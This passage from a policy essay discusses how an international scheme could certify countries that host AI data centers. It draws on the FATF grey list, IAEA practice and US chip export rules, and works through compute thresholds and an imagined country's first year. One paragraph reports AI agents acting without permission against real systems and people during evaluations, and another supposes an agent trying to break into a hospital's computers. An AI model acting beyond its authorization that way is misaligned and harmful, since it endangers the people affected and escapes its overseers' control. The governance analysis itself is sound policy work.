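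AI companies made the promises in a voluntary accord that they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

All three address AI developers and do not specify which tenants an operator should refuse or what a host state should check. A Chinese developer that trained a model in Malaysia for customers in China would fall outside the EU's law and the White House accord, and would have little reason to follow California's law. To supervise this developer, Malaysia would have to write most of the rules itself.

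The two laws also differ on what counts as harm. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and colleagues, which found that California's central terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", have no direct counterpart in EU law. It also found no duty to report near misses, so a host state that had copied these rules might never learn that a tenant's AI agent had tried and failed to break into a hospital's computers.

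Researchers also disagree on how much computing should trigger regulation. Scholefield and colleagues collected the thresholds in several proposals for international agreements. The table lists these alongside the thresholds in EU and Californian law, and shows how long the developer near Lisbon would take to reach each one with 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation.

| Threshold (operations) | Where it appears | Time to reach it |
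|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil's treaty | 42 minutes |
| 10²³ | Bilge's treaty | 3 days |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues | 1 month |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI's proposal, EU law | nearly 10 months |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | 8 years |

A host that chose the lowest threshold would have to examine jobs that finish within a few hours, while a host that chose the highest could leave this developer unexamined until the chips were obsolete.

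Even with an agreed threshold, a host would know only which models to examine. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute, which said in 2024 that tests could not yet be used to certify a system as safe. They also cite Righetti's argument that officials learn more when a model fails a test than when it passes. A model that cannot answer questions about dangerous biology is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, but a model that can answer them is not necessarily dangerous.

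A standard for host states could avoid much of this problem by testing the states' supervision instead of the models. Assessors could ask whether the host knows who owns its largest tenants, whether it has checked the operators' records, and how quickly it could suspend one customer. Similarly, the FATF checks whether banks identify their customers and report suspicions, but does not expect them to prove that anyone is a criminal.

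*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) gives an example of written criteria for governments, which it grades in tiers from S down to D. Its criteria for cross-border enforcement include whether a government has signed a cooperation agreement on AI, taken part in joint investigations since 2024, or issued decisions about foreign AI providers. A government could prepare for such a test, but an unused cooperation agreement would count as much as an active one. The FATF had the same problem before it began rating effectiveness.

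### An assessor whom tenants and governments trust

Assessors who examine an advanced model could learn trade secrets worth billions of dollars. Trager and colleagues therefore want national regulators to regulate the companies, while the international body examines the regulators. The regulator in a developer's own country would keep the developer's secrets from officials of rival states.

This protection depends on the developer training its models at home. If an American developer trains one in Abu Dhabi, the local regulator is Emirati, and the US government would be unlikely to want that regulator to study the code. The two governments could divide the work. The UAE would check who the tenant was, how many chips it used and whether the operator could cut off its access, and the United States would test the model and send the UAE the result. International assessors would then have to judge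 how well each government had done its checks.

After the Gulf War revealed hidden nuclear sites in Iraq, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began to accept information from national intelligence services. It let only a few employees see the material, punished leaks, and kept its own means of checking governments' claims. A similar arrangement could let a government warn assessors about a shell company without revealing how it knew.

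Many host states would need outside help to supervise companies. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the government bodies they surveyed had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Trager and colleagues would let a small state ask the international body to monitor companies on its behalf, while the state kept the power to punish them. Outside checks could also be more convincing. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared the agency's work to elevator inspections and doubted that people would trust a sign saying the owner had inspected the elevator.

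Whoever tests the models also needs good security. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers reported that AI agents had acted without permission against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute counted 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. A host state should not let an inexperienced agency run such tests simply because the chips are on its territory.

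Control of the organisation would also cause distrust. The IAEA reserves some board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. An AI body that did the same would give seats to the United States and China but perhaps none to Malaysia. Small states were in a similar position in 2000, when they had no seat at the meetings where the FATF judged them. Trager and colleagues propose balancing the board with countries that have no leading AI companies, and some of those seats could go to host states.

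### Who would withhold chips, finance or customers

The United States could withhold chips on its own, but sanctions through lenders or customers would require other governments to cooperate. Lenders would need a list they trusted and a reason to fear the consequences of ignoring it, and countries with large markets would have to refuse imports.

In Trager and colleagues' plan, the import ban would be the hardest part to enforce. If a Korean carmaker designed a door hinge with a model trained in an uncertified country, a customs officer could not tell the finished car from any other. Trager and colleagues describe schemes that trace certified timber from the forest to the shop, and methods for marking digital files, but concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. A ban that covered only the models themselves and paid access to them would be easier to enforce, because developers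 could document where they had trained each model.

Such a ban would also have to survive a challenge at the WTO. Trade law allows restrictions that protect safety or national security. Judges reviewing a safety measure may consider how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure would work. If other countries refused all AI products from Malaysia because of one bad tenant, Malaysia could argue that refusing that tenant's products would have been enough. The importing countries would need evidence that Malaysia's supervision had failed more generally.

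### A way off the list

Five countries need a US licence for all advanced chips unless the buyer has a US parent company, so they are already on a kind of list of host states. For a government trying to get off this list, it differs from the FATF's grey list in almost every way that matters.

| | US chip list | FATF grey list |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for listing | Risk that chips will be diverted | Published ratings of laws and their effectiveness |
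| Who decides | The US government | Member governments, by consensus |
| Action plan | None in the rule's summary | Negotiated tasks with deadlines |
| Exit | None in the rule's summary | Completed tasks, a visit and a decision by members |
| The lister's own side | Companies with a US parent are exempt if they report | Members undergo the same evaluation |

Malaysia is on the US list, and the FATF adopted a new evaluation of Malaysia's money-laundering controls in October 2025. The FATF says that relevant countries in the current round of evaluations receive recommended actions with a timetable. A Malaysian official can therefore find out what foreign governments expect of the country's banks. For data centers, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to "an unacceptable risk of diversion" without specifying how much risk would be acceptable.

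The FATF reports that Algeria and Namibia left its list in June 2026 after completing their plans on time. A minister who asks parliament for money to pay inspectors can cite such cases to show that countries do get off the list.

FATF membership also gives a country some say. Malaysia and Singapore, both members, take part in decisions about other countries as well as hearing criticism of themselves, but they have no such say over the chip list.

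The exemption for American companies is harder to defend than the speed of the US decision. If the danger is that chips will leave Malaysia, it applies to American operators too, because a warehouse employee can also steal chips from them. The G7 (2025) says its members are taking part in the FATF's current evaluations, but no comparable body examines how the United States supervises its own data centers.

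The US government can argue that it wrote the chip list to stop smuggling, not to reform governments, and that the FATF's process would be far too slow when a shipment of servers may be about to leave. That justifies imposing licences quickly, but the rule could still state the conditions for removing them. The rule is also partly meant to change how governments behave, since it threatens wider penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

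### An invented host state's first year

Lorvania, an imaginary country of five million people, has one 60-megawatt data center. A Canadian company operates it, and an Indian developer rents 40,000 H100s there. At 40% utilisation, the developer could pass Trager and colleagues' threshold of 10²⁴ operations in under 18 hours. It could pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in about a week and California's threshold of 10²⁶ in 73 days. The US rule on Chinese tenants does not apply to an Indian company, so Lorvania can earn money from the developer without asking it anything.

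Now suppose that Lorvania joins a certification scheme and has a year to prepare for its first evaluation.

| Months | What Lorvania does | What assessors look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Passes a law that licenses large data centers and lets an agency suspend a tenant | A budget, trained staff and a quick appeal |
| 2–4 | Collects the operator's files on the tenant's owners, chips and stated work | Mistakes that the agency found and corrected |
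| 4–7 | Agrees with India on who tests the model, and with Canada on access to usage logs | Useful answers to real requests |
| 6–9 | Counts servers, compares bills with the stated work and rehearses a suspension | The time from the order to the loss of access |
| 10–12 | Receives the assessors and negotiates tasks for whatever is still missing | Records and interviews that agree with each other |

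The files in the second row should come first if Lorvania can get them under an existing building permit or lease. The developer could finish five training runs of 10²⁶ operations in the year that Lorvania has to prepare. The FATF can give a country a year to improve because money laundering is a continuing problem, but a year without supervision may be enough for a developer to train a dangerous model and copy it elsewhere.

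Lorvania also has no AI model standard to enforce. It could require the developer to follow the EU's duties on testing and incident reports, even for a model that the developer will not sell in Europe. India would run the tests or choose someone to do so, and Lorvania would suspend the account if the developer refused to cooperate. To save money, Lorvania could ask the international body to inspect its only large site.

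If the assessors found a good law but no working agency, members might withhold the Canadian operator's next 10,000 chips until Lorvania hired and trained its inspectors. The operator would then have a strong reason to lobby Lorvania's government. If the operator had no plans to expand, withholding chips would put little pressure on it, and importing countries would have to restrict sales of the Indian developer's model instead. Lorvania could regain its certificate once visitors confirmed that the inspectors were working.

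### Objections and replies

Rivalry between the United States and China could keep a worldwide scheme from starting. Trager and colleagues accept that the great powers' interests diverge more in AI than they did in aviation or in nuclear power, where all of them wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests starting with a few major players. Aviation offers some encouragement, since 52 governments negotiated ICAO's founding treaty in about a month in 1944 and the Soviet Union did not join until 1970. But many data centers in Southeast Asia depend on Chinese customers, while few airlines depended on Soviet ones.

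China could also respond to an American-led scheme with one of its own. Malaysia might then need two certificates with conflicting conditions, one to buy chips and another to keep its Chinese tenants. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses the possibility that AI governance will fragment into a "regime complex" of several overlapping institutions. In that case, a host might look for the most lenient certifier, as shipowners look for a lenient flag.

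*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the United States should concentrate on domestic rules because international institutions are weakening, and that private organisations can work across borders more easily than governments. Such organisations could audit a willing developer in several countries, but their only sanction would be to withdraw approval. They could not enter a building in Johor or enforce an order to cut off a tenant, as Malaysian police can.

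Host states may object that foreign officials have no right to grade their laws. Certification would leave them free to write those laws and choose their own regulators, and inspectors could enter only with their consent. But a state is less free to refuse consent if refusing means losing access to chips. Poor countries have particular reason to worry about being listed. In the FATF's fourth round of evaluations, 22 of the 54 African states were placed on the grey list, according to the Commonwealth Lawyers Association, which discusses the listings alongside the limited capacity of African institutions. Eight were still on the list in February 2026, and four of those have since left.

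Rewards might make the scheme more acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* predicts that many countries without leading AI companies will join only if they receive a share of the benefits. Ho and colleagues suggest offering access to advanced models or computing as an incentive. For example, a host that passed its evaluation could receive chip licences faster and get some computing time for its universities.

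Governments could also use a list to help their own companies, as the exemption for American operators already does. This favouritism would be easier to see and challenge if the criteria were published and a group of governments made the decisions, especially if American operators had to pass the same checks. These measures would not prevent it entirely, because trade law gives governments wide freedom to decide what their security requires.

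When the FATF grey-lists a country, thousands of banks react independently, whereas the United States alone controls the export of most advanced chips. Ho and colleagues consider this concentration an advantage because a few countries can attach conditions to access. But each penalty would then be a political choice. The United States might spare a partner such as the UAE, and nobody could credibly threaten to cut the United States off from Nvidia's chips.

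Rules may also fall behind the technology. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to train a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold every two years. The FATF took about five years to write detailed rules on cryptocurrency. In that time, the computing needed would fall to about one three-hundredth, so a threshold that was sensible at the start would miss most of the models it was meant to cover.

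Governments could keep the thresholds out of the main agreement and let a technical committee change them. Miotti and Wasil's treaty would have its members review the threshold at least once a year, but Scholefield and colleagues cite other researchers who would revise such limits as often as every couple of months. The committee would need to know how efficient the latest methods were, which developers prefer to keep secret. Trager and colleagues argue that regulators could estimate this from a model's test scores and the computing used to train it, without seeing the methods. Host states' most important duties would change more slowly. Lorvania would need to know who owned its largest tenant and how to suspend it, whatever training method the tenant used.
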